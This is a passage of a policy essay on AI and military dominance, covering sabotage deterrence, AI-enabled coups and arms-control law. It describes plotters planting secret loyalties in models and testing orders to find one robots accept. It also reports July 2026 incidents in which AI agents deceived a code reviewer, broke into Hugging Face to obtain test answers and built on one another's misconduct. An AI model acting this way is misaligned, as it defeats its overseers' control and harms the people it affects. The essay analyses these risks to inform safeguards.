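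*Against racing to AGI* adds that the arrangement would probably be temporary. Sabotage can slow the largest projects, but research continues, and better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers reach the same level without giant data centers. AI may also make projects very hard to hack or infiltrate, which would leave rivals with only missiles to threaten them. A government might then fire at a data center because it wrongly believed that a dangerous project was inside.

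### The reply to the critics

Hendrycks and Khoja respond in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that critics have taken the comparison with nuclear weapons too literally. Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation, so the victim must know who attacked and still have weapons left. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotaging a project before it succeeds, which can work even if nobody finds out who did it and doesn't require the saboteur to survive a first strike.

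Hendrycks and Khoja also think vague thresholds can deter. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyber-attack on critical infrastructure, but they have never defined how much damage would trigger this, and no rival has tried to find out. Mild sabotage can warn a rival that its project is getting too close to a threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months or years. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears that it could take days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to escalate gradually.

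They reply to the RAND authors that the threat is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. That state has to spend money and time protecting its project, which slows it down, and everyone else learns its intentions from its refusal. They consider the danger of escalation inherent in any race to superintelligence, since rivals would be tempted to attack with or without a theory of deterrence. They therefore think it is better to agree on warnings and inspections beforehand.

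This reply answers the objection about attribution well. It is less convincing on thresholds, because companies already use AI for part of their research and will hand over the rest gradually, so spies could easily disagree about whether people still have a meaningful role. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the race creates the danger of escalation, but a doctrine of preparing attacks on data centers could also make governments quicker to launch them. Much depends on whether the inspections and warnings come first. Governments currently have an incentive to spy and sabotage, and there is little sign of the agreements that are supposed to keep it under control.

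Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the rival. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If China did that, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they are a useful check on the claim that MAIM is already the default.

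The first of those guesses depends on China's ability to retaliate after a first strike. If China trusts its submarines and mobile missiles to survive, it has less reason to fear American superintelligence or attack American data centers. If it doubts they would survive, sabotage becomes much more tempting, and China has to act while its missiles still work. The most extreme form of sabotage Delaney describes is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse could wreck power grids and data centers across the country and set AI development back by years. Even a few warheads that got past American defenses might be enough to do this.

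## Who would control an automated force

Even if neither nuclear retaliation nor sabotage stopped the leading state, its robots would serve it only while the right people commanded them. A president, a general or the head of an AI company might use them to seize power at home, or the AI might stop following anyone's orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes in detail the danger of people seizing power. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and strategy, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers, though no such robots exist yet.

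### Why leaders need soldiers to cooperate

A ruler who orders troops to surround a parliament or shoot into a crowd depends on many people, and any of them can refuse or warn the victims. In August 1991 the Soviet defense minister and the head of the secret police helped lead a coup in Moscow. Officers of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. But refusals do not always prevent violence. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government replaced him and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

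Large plots are also hard to keep secret. Suppose each participant has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plan. A plot with 10 people stays secret about 90 percent of the time, one with 100 people about 37 percent, and one with 1,000 people almost never. If robots replaced 990 of those 1,000 people, the plot would again stay secret about 90 percent of the time.

A thousand robots running the same program would probably all obey an order or all refuse it, unlike the hundreds of people in a battalion, whose consciences differ. A plotter with a private copy of the robots' software might also be able to find out in advance which they would do, by secretly testing thousands of versions of the order. Sounding out an officer is more dangerous because the officer may report it. If the software refused 99.9 percent of the versions, 5,000 independent attempts would almost certainly turn up one that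 it accepted. Davidson and colleagues suggest that plotters could use AI to look for legal arguments that would persuade the machines.

### How few soldiers a coup takes

A coup plotter would not need to control the whole army. Davidson and colleagues cite three coups by small forces: 150 soldiers in Gabon in 1963, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 in Ghana in 1981.

The Gabon example has the wrong date and outcome. The coup took place in February 1964 and failed when French paratroopers restored President Léon M'ba within two days. Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* counts a coup as successful only if its leaders hold power for at least a week, and lists Gabon's as an attempt. It confirms the dates and success of the other two coups. It doesn't give the number of soldiers, but it records 50 deaths in Ghana, so the fighting there probably involved far more than 10 people.

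Dahomey is the best of the three examples. The 60 soldiers were about 4 percent of an army of roughly 1,500, and they won because the rest did not stop them. The case is weaker evidence about a great power, which has far more troops who might intervene. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, partly because soldiers there expect one another to stay loyal. Robots could remove that protection if a plotter could keep most of them from intervening.

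### A command structure loyal to one person

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to gain control of enough military force. In the most direct, a head of state, who is often commander in chief, insists that robot soldiers obey presidential orders. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which takes priority. The armed forces rush to deploy them because a rival seems to be ahead. Later, the president orders the robots to close the legislature and supplies a legal excuse, and they comply.

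A coup using robots that follow illegal orders requires widespread autonomous robots, a leader with enough authority to shape their rules, and testing that misses conflicts between orders and the law. Nobody has to be planning it when the robots enter service. Such robots are easy to build by mistake because developers currently design military AI to follow instructions and leave human operators responsible for legality.

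The plan is most likely to fail while people are still writing the rules, because engineers, military lawyers and legislators could all object then. It is much less certain that they would object in an emergency, against a president with a plausible military reason.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. A secretly loyal system would look for ways to help its real controller, as a human spy does, whereas a simple backdoor makes a system misbehave in response to a few preset inputs.

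Davidson and colleagues consider an executive at a leading AI company the person most likely to seize power with an automated force. In their scenario, the executive replaces most of the researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on to the successors it designs. Weapons makers use these models to write software for robots, the robots pass the military's tests, and the executive eventually orders them to seize power. This can work only if AI does nearly all AI research, few people monitor that research, and the company is too far ahead for outsiders to check its models properly.

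The first insertion of the loyalty is probably the weakest point, because human colleagues or other AI models might notice it. Later generations of models would help hide the loyalty, but it would still have to survive each round of training. If it had a 90 percent chance of surviving each round, it would have a 59 percent chance of surviving five.

Auditors' ability to find a hidden objective in an AI model depends on what they can examine. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, investigators with access to a model's training data found an objective that the experimenters had hidden in it, while a team that could only question the model did not. An armed force that buys a finished product without the training data would have the same limited access as the team that failed.

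### Hijacking robots already in service

Someone with much better hacking AI than everyone else could look for flaws in many military systems, then disable some robots and take command of others at the same time. Davidson and colleagues imagine a president who is one of the few officials with access to the best hacking AI and uses it to impose martial law. Such an attack would work only if the attacker had a large lead in hacking, the army depended on autonomous machines, and many of those machines shared the same flaws.

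Taking command of the robots would probably be the hardest part. An attacker who wants to use a robot in a coup has to make it accept new orders and keep working while its owners try to get it back, which is harder than making it crash. The attack also has to reach most of the force quickly, because the first failures would warn everyone else. But a plotter who already had a few hundred loyal troops might only need to disable the machines that could stop them, so hacking is more useful for supporting a coup than for carrying out a whole one.

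### A secret army

A plotter could also build a new robot force, even if the armed forces had no robots. AI would design the weapons and automated factories would make them, so no workers could alert the authorities. A head of state could buy the machines as a personal guard, through an office with little oversight. A company could build a huge civilian robot industry and convert it to weapons production only when the government tried to break the company up. Davidson and colleagues consider it riskier and less plausible for an executive to build weapons in secret from the start.

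A military route to dominance requires AI that can do physical as well as mental work, and almost exclusive access to it. It is most likely to fail at production, because factories, motors and explosives take time to obtain and leave traces. But a coup needs far fewer machines than a war between great powers. Suppliers that were behind schedule in the Pentagon's main small-drone program still delivered 13,440 drones in five months, and a few thousand might be enough to threaten a country's leaders.

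A loyal command structure looks like the most realistic of the four paths because it requires only obedient robots and a leader with the legal authority to command them. It doesn't require technical deception or a lead over other AI developers.

### Why one flaw can affect the whole force

Identical copies of a program contain the same flaws and hidden loyalties, whereas a plotter who bribes or deceives one officer gains no control over the next. Armed forces usually buy from several companies, which makes it harder for one person to control all the robots. How much this protects against a takeover depends on the share of the force a plotter needs.

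The earlier example of a force divided among four programs applies to loyalty as well as hacking. Suppose each of the four suppliers' software has an independent 5 percent chance of being secretly loyal to the same plotter. The last column of the table covers the case where all four suppliers build on one company's AI and that AI is the only source of risk.

| Share of the force the plotter needs | One supplier | Four independent suppliers | Four suppliers using one company's AI |
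|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 5% | 18.5% | 5% |
| Half | 5% | 1.4% | 5% |
| All of it | 5% | Less than 0.001% | 5% |

Using independent suppliers makes it much harder for someone to control half of the robot force, but easier to control a quarter of it. It therefore protects a country only if the other robots, or human troops, would fight back. Most of Dahomey's army, for example, did not fight back.

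The suppliers may not be independent either. Davidson and colleagues expect that if one company's AI is far better than the rest, every weapons maker may have to use it to stay competitive. AI systems working in a rush may also reuse the same code in many weapons. An army could then lose most of its robots to a single flaw, even if they came from a dozen manufacturers.

### Slow adoption and the need for people

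Armed forces are a long way from handing most of their work to robots. Ukraine's ground robots still need human operators, and people make most of the decisions to fire. Davidson and colleagues reply that a coup needs only part of an army, and that fast progress in military AI would put governments under great pressure to automate.

They also describe a coup that needs no robots. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, plotters could hack it to tell them all at once that the coup had succeeded and had the army's support. Coups often work by convincing potential opponents that resistance is pointless. This danger could therefore arise well before fully autonomous armies exist.

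Robots also need people to recharge, rearm and repair them, and those people could refuse, but their refusal might come too late. Gabon's plotters seized the presidential palace in a single night, and a fully charged ground robot can run for about five hours. Mechanics would have more power in the following days and weeks, as batteries ran down and parts broke. The need for human support is therefore a weak protection against a sudden seizure of power but a stronger one against lasting rule by robots. This protection would disappear if machines could also do the repairs, run the power stations and replace striking workers.

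### Safeguards on command

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train military AI to follow the law and refuse illegal orders. This is difficult because a robot usually has less information about events than a soldier does, and a plotter could feed it false reports. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may also disagree about what the law requires.

Someone has to decide how robot soldiers interpret unclear rules, and the choice can create a new danger. If the robots follow the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people gain power over them. If they defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If they rely on their own reading, someone might persuade them with a clever loophole. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing the systems beforehand on as many strange and controversial cases as possible.

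They also suggest, more tentatively, a simpler rule under which autonomous weapons would never fire on their own country's citizens and only human troops would deal with an armed uprising. The robots could still fight foreign invaders or other machines on home soil, so loyal robots could resist hijacked ones.

No single person should be able to direct enough robots to stage a coup. Each junior officer could control a small group, so a president attempting a coup would have to persuade many of them. Alternatively, orders to large groups could require approval from several people, and perhaps a court could veto those orders. Both arrangements bring back some of the human check that automation removes, but they slow the force down, and speed is a major reason to automate. One compromise is to require more approvals for bigger decisions. A drone could then attack a missile launcher quickly, while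 an order to send a thousand robots into the capital would need many signatures.

Other proposals deal with the software:

- Armed forces would buy robots from several suppliers that build on different companies' AI.
- AI companies would give auditors access to training data, have several people review all the code used to build a model, and divide the work among teams so that no small group could plant a secret loyalty.
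- Defenders would get powerful hacking AI before anyone else and use it to repair military systems.
- Every autonomous weapon would have a remote off-switch that works without relying on the AI's judgment.

The off-switch gives hackers another way in, and a plotter who controlled it could turn off the robots that opposed the coup. Control of the switch would also need to be divided.

A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Davidson and colleagues reply that some would be written into contracts that a government cannot change alone, and that many leaders would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. That seems reasonable, though nobody has tested it. Robots that reliably refused illegal orders might make coups harder than they are now, since plotters could not win them over with money or promotions.

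### When the AI exceeds its orders

A coup plotter and a lawful government both need machines that follow orders. Davidson and colleagues point out that if developers failed to give an AI the goals they intended, a coup could succeed at first and then end with the AI taking power for itself. In July 2026, AI agents went well beyond their instructions in two sets of security tests, though no public case of such behavior involves a weapon.

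AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven different models tried to solve a hacking challenge. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of their 43 runs (about one in five), and agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of their 35 runs.

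In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving the person who reviewed it. Nobody had told it to do so. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and some of them took up its work. The runs were therefore not fully independent, and the rates may not apply elsewhere.

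AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Some of the instructions were also faulty and led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. It is unclear how far the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, went further, because the agents broke out of their test environment. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI had asked its models to solve a set of 898 hacking problems, and they broke into Hugging Face on July 11 to get the answers. Hugging Face shut them out two days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with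 its public models. OpenAI confirmed on July 21, in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one.

Other agents did not act as a check. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer, reports that METR studied about 1,200 of the agents involved and found no evidence that any had tried to warn a human. One agent's misconduct can also help other agents. In AISI's tests, the agent that offered to collaborate left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

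These cases are weak evidence about today's attack drones, whose small image-recognition models cannot make plans or deceive anyone. The agents in both July incidents were trying to finish the task they had been given, so the cases also don't show AI seeking power.

They matter much more for military hacking agents and for AI that might plan operations or direct swarms. An army would also switch off the filters that block hacking, give its agents access to outside networks, and set them very hard tasks. The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE project, for example, calls for agents that attack enemy networks with minimal human oversight. AISI learned of its problem because its security team noticed unusual traffic, and it stopped every run within about an hour. An army could not do that with an agent inside an isolated enemy network.

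The two incidents are also a reason not to rely on robots to police one another. If members of a swarm build on a neighbor's misconduct instead of reporting it, adding more robots may spread a failure rather than contain it. A monitor that runs different software and doesn't take part in the task should be safer, though neither incident tested one.

A runaway agent could also start a conflict that its owner did not want. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI's public confirmation came ten days after the agents got in. If a military agent strayed into a rival's power grid or nuclear command system during a crisis, the rival would probably have to decide how to respond before anyone could show that the intrusion was an accident.

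## Laws, treaties and company rules that limit these weapons

No treaty specifically bans robot soldiers or cyber-weapons. The laws of war cover both, as they do all weapons. The other limits are military regulations, voluntary norms, political promises and companies' terms of use. A government seeking dominance could rewrite or ignore most of these limits, though they have more influence on how armed forces use the weapons in ordinary wars.

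### The laws of war

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, require attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. They must also take precautions, such as checking the target, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. More than 170 states have accepted these rules by joining a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined, but it accepts the basic principles as customary law that binds every state.

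Whether an autonomous weapon is legal depends largely on where and how a commander uses it. A Harpy hunting radars over an empty desert raises few legal problems. Over a city, the radar may stand on the roof of an apartment block, and the Harpy cannot weigh the lives inside against the value of the target. The commander has to make that judgment before launch, and it becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches. The law also forbids attacking people who are surrendering, so a robot that attacks people on its own would have to recognize surrender.

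Evidence of violations usually emerges afterwards, from wreckage, video and witnesses. A prosecutor has to prove what a person knew or intended, which is hard when software chose the target. The International Criminal Court can try individuals for war crimes, but the United States, Russia and China are not members. States that joined the 1977 agreement must check that each new weapon is lawful, but they review their own weapons and rarely publish the results.

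In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirmed that international law applies to these weapons. Few governments deny this, but governments disagree about whether existing law is enough.

### Cyber-attack and the UN's norms

The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's permission. The Tallinn Manual, which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-backed center in Estonia, treats a cyber-attack as force if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. The experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, since it broke machinery. In wartime, hackers have to spare civilians, and an attacker would struggle to justify a program as indiscriminate as NotPetya. But the experts disagreed about whether deleting data counts as an attack when nothing physical breaks, so the rules may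 not fully cover the mass deletion that Rosen and Kraprayoon fear.

In July 2015, experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary peacetime norms. One is that a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. Five months later, Russian hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid. If American officials' account of the Caracas raid is right, the United States did something similar in 2026.

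The victim of such an attack notices the damage quickly but may need months to prove who caused it. Breaking a norm also carries no penalty. States have since created a permanent UN body to discuss the subject. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, reports that everyone welcomed the body but states increasingly use cyberspace for conflict.

### The Pentagon's directive

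The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend a ship or base, such as the Phalanx, are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent.

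The directive excludes cyber-weapons, so the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE agents don't need this approval.

The directive binds only the Pentagon, and the people best placed to notice a breach work there. Congress has some oversight, because the department must notify it of changes to the directive and report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave officials until early September to update the directive, and it is unclear whether they did so in time. Hegseth's January strategy created a board to waive non-statutory requirements. Since the directive is not a law, the board might be able to set parts of it aside.

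### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons. An expert group took over the talks in 2017. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its most recent mandate was to draft the elements of an agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026.

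The group finished in September. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, announced that all 128 states had accepted the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Magnus Løvold, who covers disarmament and favors a treaty, calls the text heavily watered down.

The review conference then had to decide whether to start negotiating. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker over the week. Early on, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. Russia's chief delegate reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Supporters offered a "framework protocol," then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two o'clock on the last night, they proposed only to "negotiate"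 an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia still refused. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" in the text, and the prohibitions had been removed.

The expert group will work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward." The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. Those states could negotiate one outside the CCW, without Russia and the United States. New binding rules within the CCW are very unlikely before 2029, because states would still have to adopt and ratify them after the drafting ends.

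### Votes in the General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions on weapons are not binding, but no single state can block them, so the votes are a good record of where governments stand. The 2023 figures in the table are those the United Nations reported for the Assembly's disarmament committee. The other figures come from the full Assembly.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
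|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

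In October 2026, 163 states supported that year's UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Support for UN resolutions has barely changed, but the United States has moved from support to opposition. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. It argued that the 2025 text might lead toward global governance of the technology. China abstained from votes on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025. The states most able to build a large robot force are therefore among the least willing to support limits on it.

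### Human control of nuclear launch

In the last resolution in the table, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Three of them, the United States, Britain and France, had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Russia has made no comparable pledge.

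The promises cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI could still influence that decision. If a president had ten minutes to respond to a warning and only an AI system's assessment to go on, the president would formally be in control but have little chance to question the assessment.

Outsiders would probably not notice a breach of these pledges, because no state lets foreigners inspect its nuclear command software. The Soviet Union's partly automatic "dead hand" went into service in 1985, and the Western public learned of it in 1993. The pledges are political statements that a later government can drop. Their main strength is that leaders have good reasons of their own to keep control of the launch decision.

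### Why compliance is hard to check

A drone that needs a person's approval for every attack can look exactly like one that does not, because the difference may be a single software setting. Inspectors could examine the code, but after they left the owner could send the drone another version within seconds.

Suppose 5 percent of a country's drones break a rule against full autonomy. Inspectors who check 60 drones at random have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one illegal drone. If the breach were visible, like an extra warhead on a missile, they would probably catch it. If they can recognize only one illegal drone in ten, their chance of catching the country falls to 26 percent, and they would have to check about 600 drones to raise it back to 95 percent. If the country switches its drones to full autonomy only when war begins, no number of earlier inspections will find the breach.

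A state could keep tamper-resistant records showing which person approved each attack. These would help its own courts and commanders, but a rival would have to trust that the records were complete. Limits on the number of drones or the factories that make them would be easier to check, though small drones are easy to hide and many civilian models can carry explosives.

Limits on cyber-weapons are even harder to verify. A state can show inspectors a missile and still use it later, but if it shows them an exploit, they learn which flaw to repair, and the weapon soon stops working. Inspectors also can't confirm that a state has destroyed every copy of a file.

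### Earlier attempts at arms control

| Agreement | What it limited | How others could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules, 1936 | Sinking merchant ships without first getting the crew to safety | Survivors' reports | Major navies abandoned them in the Second World War |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret program |
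| INF Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet land-based missiles of medium range | Inspectors watched the destruction | Eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles; collapsed in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Inspections of stocks and factories | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | Distinctive injuries | No widespread use |
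| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Anti-personnel mines | Members' reports and outside monitors | The United States, Russia and China never joined |

The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent for the talks in Geneva, because it came out of the same convention and took effect before armies relied on the weapon. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, while drones are already central to the war in Ukraine, and jamming gives both sides a strong reason to make them more autonomous. Drones are more like submarines in this respect. Submarines lost most of their advantage if they surfaced to rescue crews, so navies abandoned the 1936 rules when obeying them became a military handicap.

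The INF Treaty worked for three decades partly because missiles are large enough to count. Cyber-weapons are more like biological weapons, since the work behind them also has peaceful uses and can be done in ordinary laboratories. The treaty's methods might work for large data centers and rocket launches, but not for the software on a drone.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the mine ban. Governments negotiated that ban outside the CCW after talks there, which required consensus, had produced only weak restrictions. Its members have destroyed tens of millions of mines. But the great powers never joined, and several European members decided to leave after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made them feel less safe. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers could still protect civilians in many wars, but it would not restrain the only states that could plausibly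 seek dominance.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Companies can also limit military AI by refusing to supply it for certain uses. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its model Claude but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon objected to these terms in the fall of 2025, while it was arranging to add Claude to an internal platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). The Pentagon wanted wording that allowed all lawful uses.

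Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the appeals court's opinion. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Officials had up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

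Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon feared that a supplier that restricted such uses might make its software fail during an operation. It said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link this episode to the capture of Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

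Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and Trump's government-wide ban. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim." MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026) reports that Lin ruled officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

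On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the broader law behind it covers any supplier that can alter a product to stop it working, even if the supplier has good intentions. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion, not a company's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

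For now, an American AI company can refuse to let the armed forces use its models in autonomous weapons, but it may lose far more than the contract. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. A refusal restrains a government only if other suppliers refuse too. Even if all the leading companies refused, they might delay a military project by less than a year, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. A company also has trouble detecting violations of its limits on military use, because much military work takes place on classified networks.

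### Export controls

Export controls are meant to slow a rival's AI, but they don't limit what either side does with its own. They are much less dangerous than the sabotage that MAIM relies on. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. Enforcement depends on data-center owners knowing who their customers are, which a front company could hide.

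The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If each new model is 5 months behind the frontier on release and falls further behind until the next one, the average lag is 8 months with releases every 6 months and 11 months with releases every 12. The rule would then add about 3 months to the American lead, or more if a shortage of chips also made each model weaker. This delay could matter for hacking, but much less for drones, whose small computers need no data center.

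China proposed its own export controls on October 16. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover 23 technologies, including some models, AI agents and computing clusters. Foreign users could still reach Chinese models through websites and apps, and technology already released openly would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. These rules would do little to slow the United States, which has the stronger models. China's existing license requirements for rare-earth magnets are a greater threat to American drone production.

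### A ban, regulation or no new rules

Human Rights Watch (2024) calls for a new treaty banning "killer robots." UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a ban and describes such weapons as "morally repugnant." Supporters of a ban argue that it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, however accurate it is, and they want to ban the weapons before they spread further.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the two kinds as weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people. The ICRC warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users probably won't know exactly who or what such a weapon will strike. Under its proposal,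 the Phalanx could still shoot down missiles, but a robot guarding a trench would need a person to approve each shot at a soldier.

Russia argues that existing law covers these weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns with defense interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it argued that autonomy could save civilians by making weapons more accurate, and that governments should not stigmatize the technology.

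Russia is right that the basic rules already apply, but those rules leave open how long a weapon may search for targets by itself, or how much a commander must know before launching it. The American argument could prove correct for some weapons, though nobody has published a wartime comparison that would settle it. The ICRC's approach seems the most workable of the three because it deals with the most dangerous uses while leaving armies the defensive systems they are least likely to give up, though compliance would still be very hard to verify.

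The ICRC's rules would do little to prevent military dominance even if every state obeyed them. An attacker would most need to destroy radars, ships and missile launchers, and the rules would restrict but not ban a swarm that does this, because it does not target people. The talks in Geneva also don't cover AI agents that attack computer networks.
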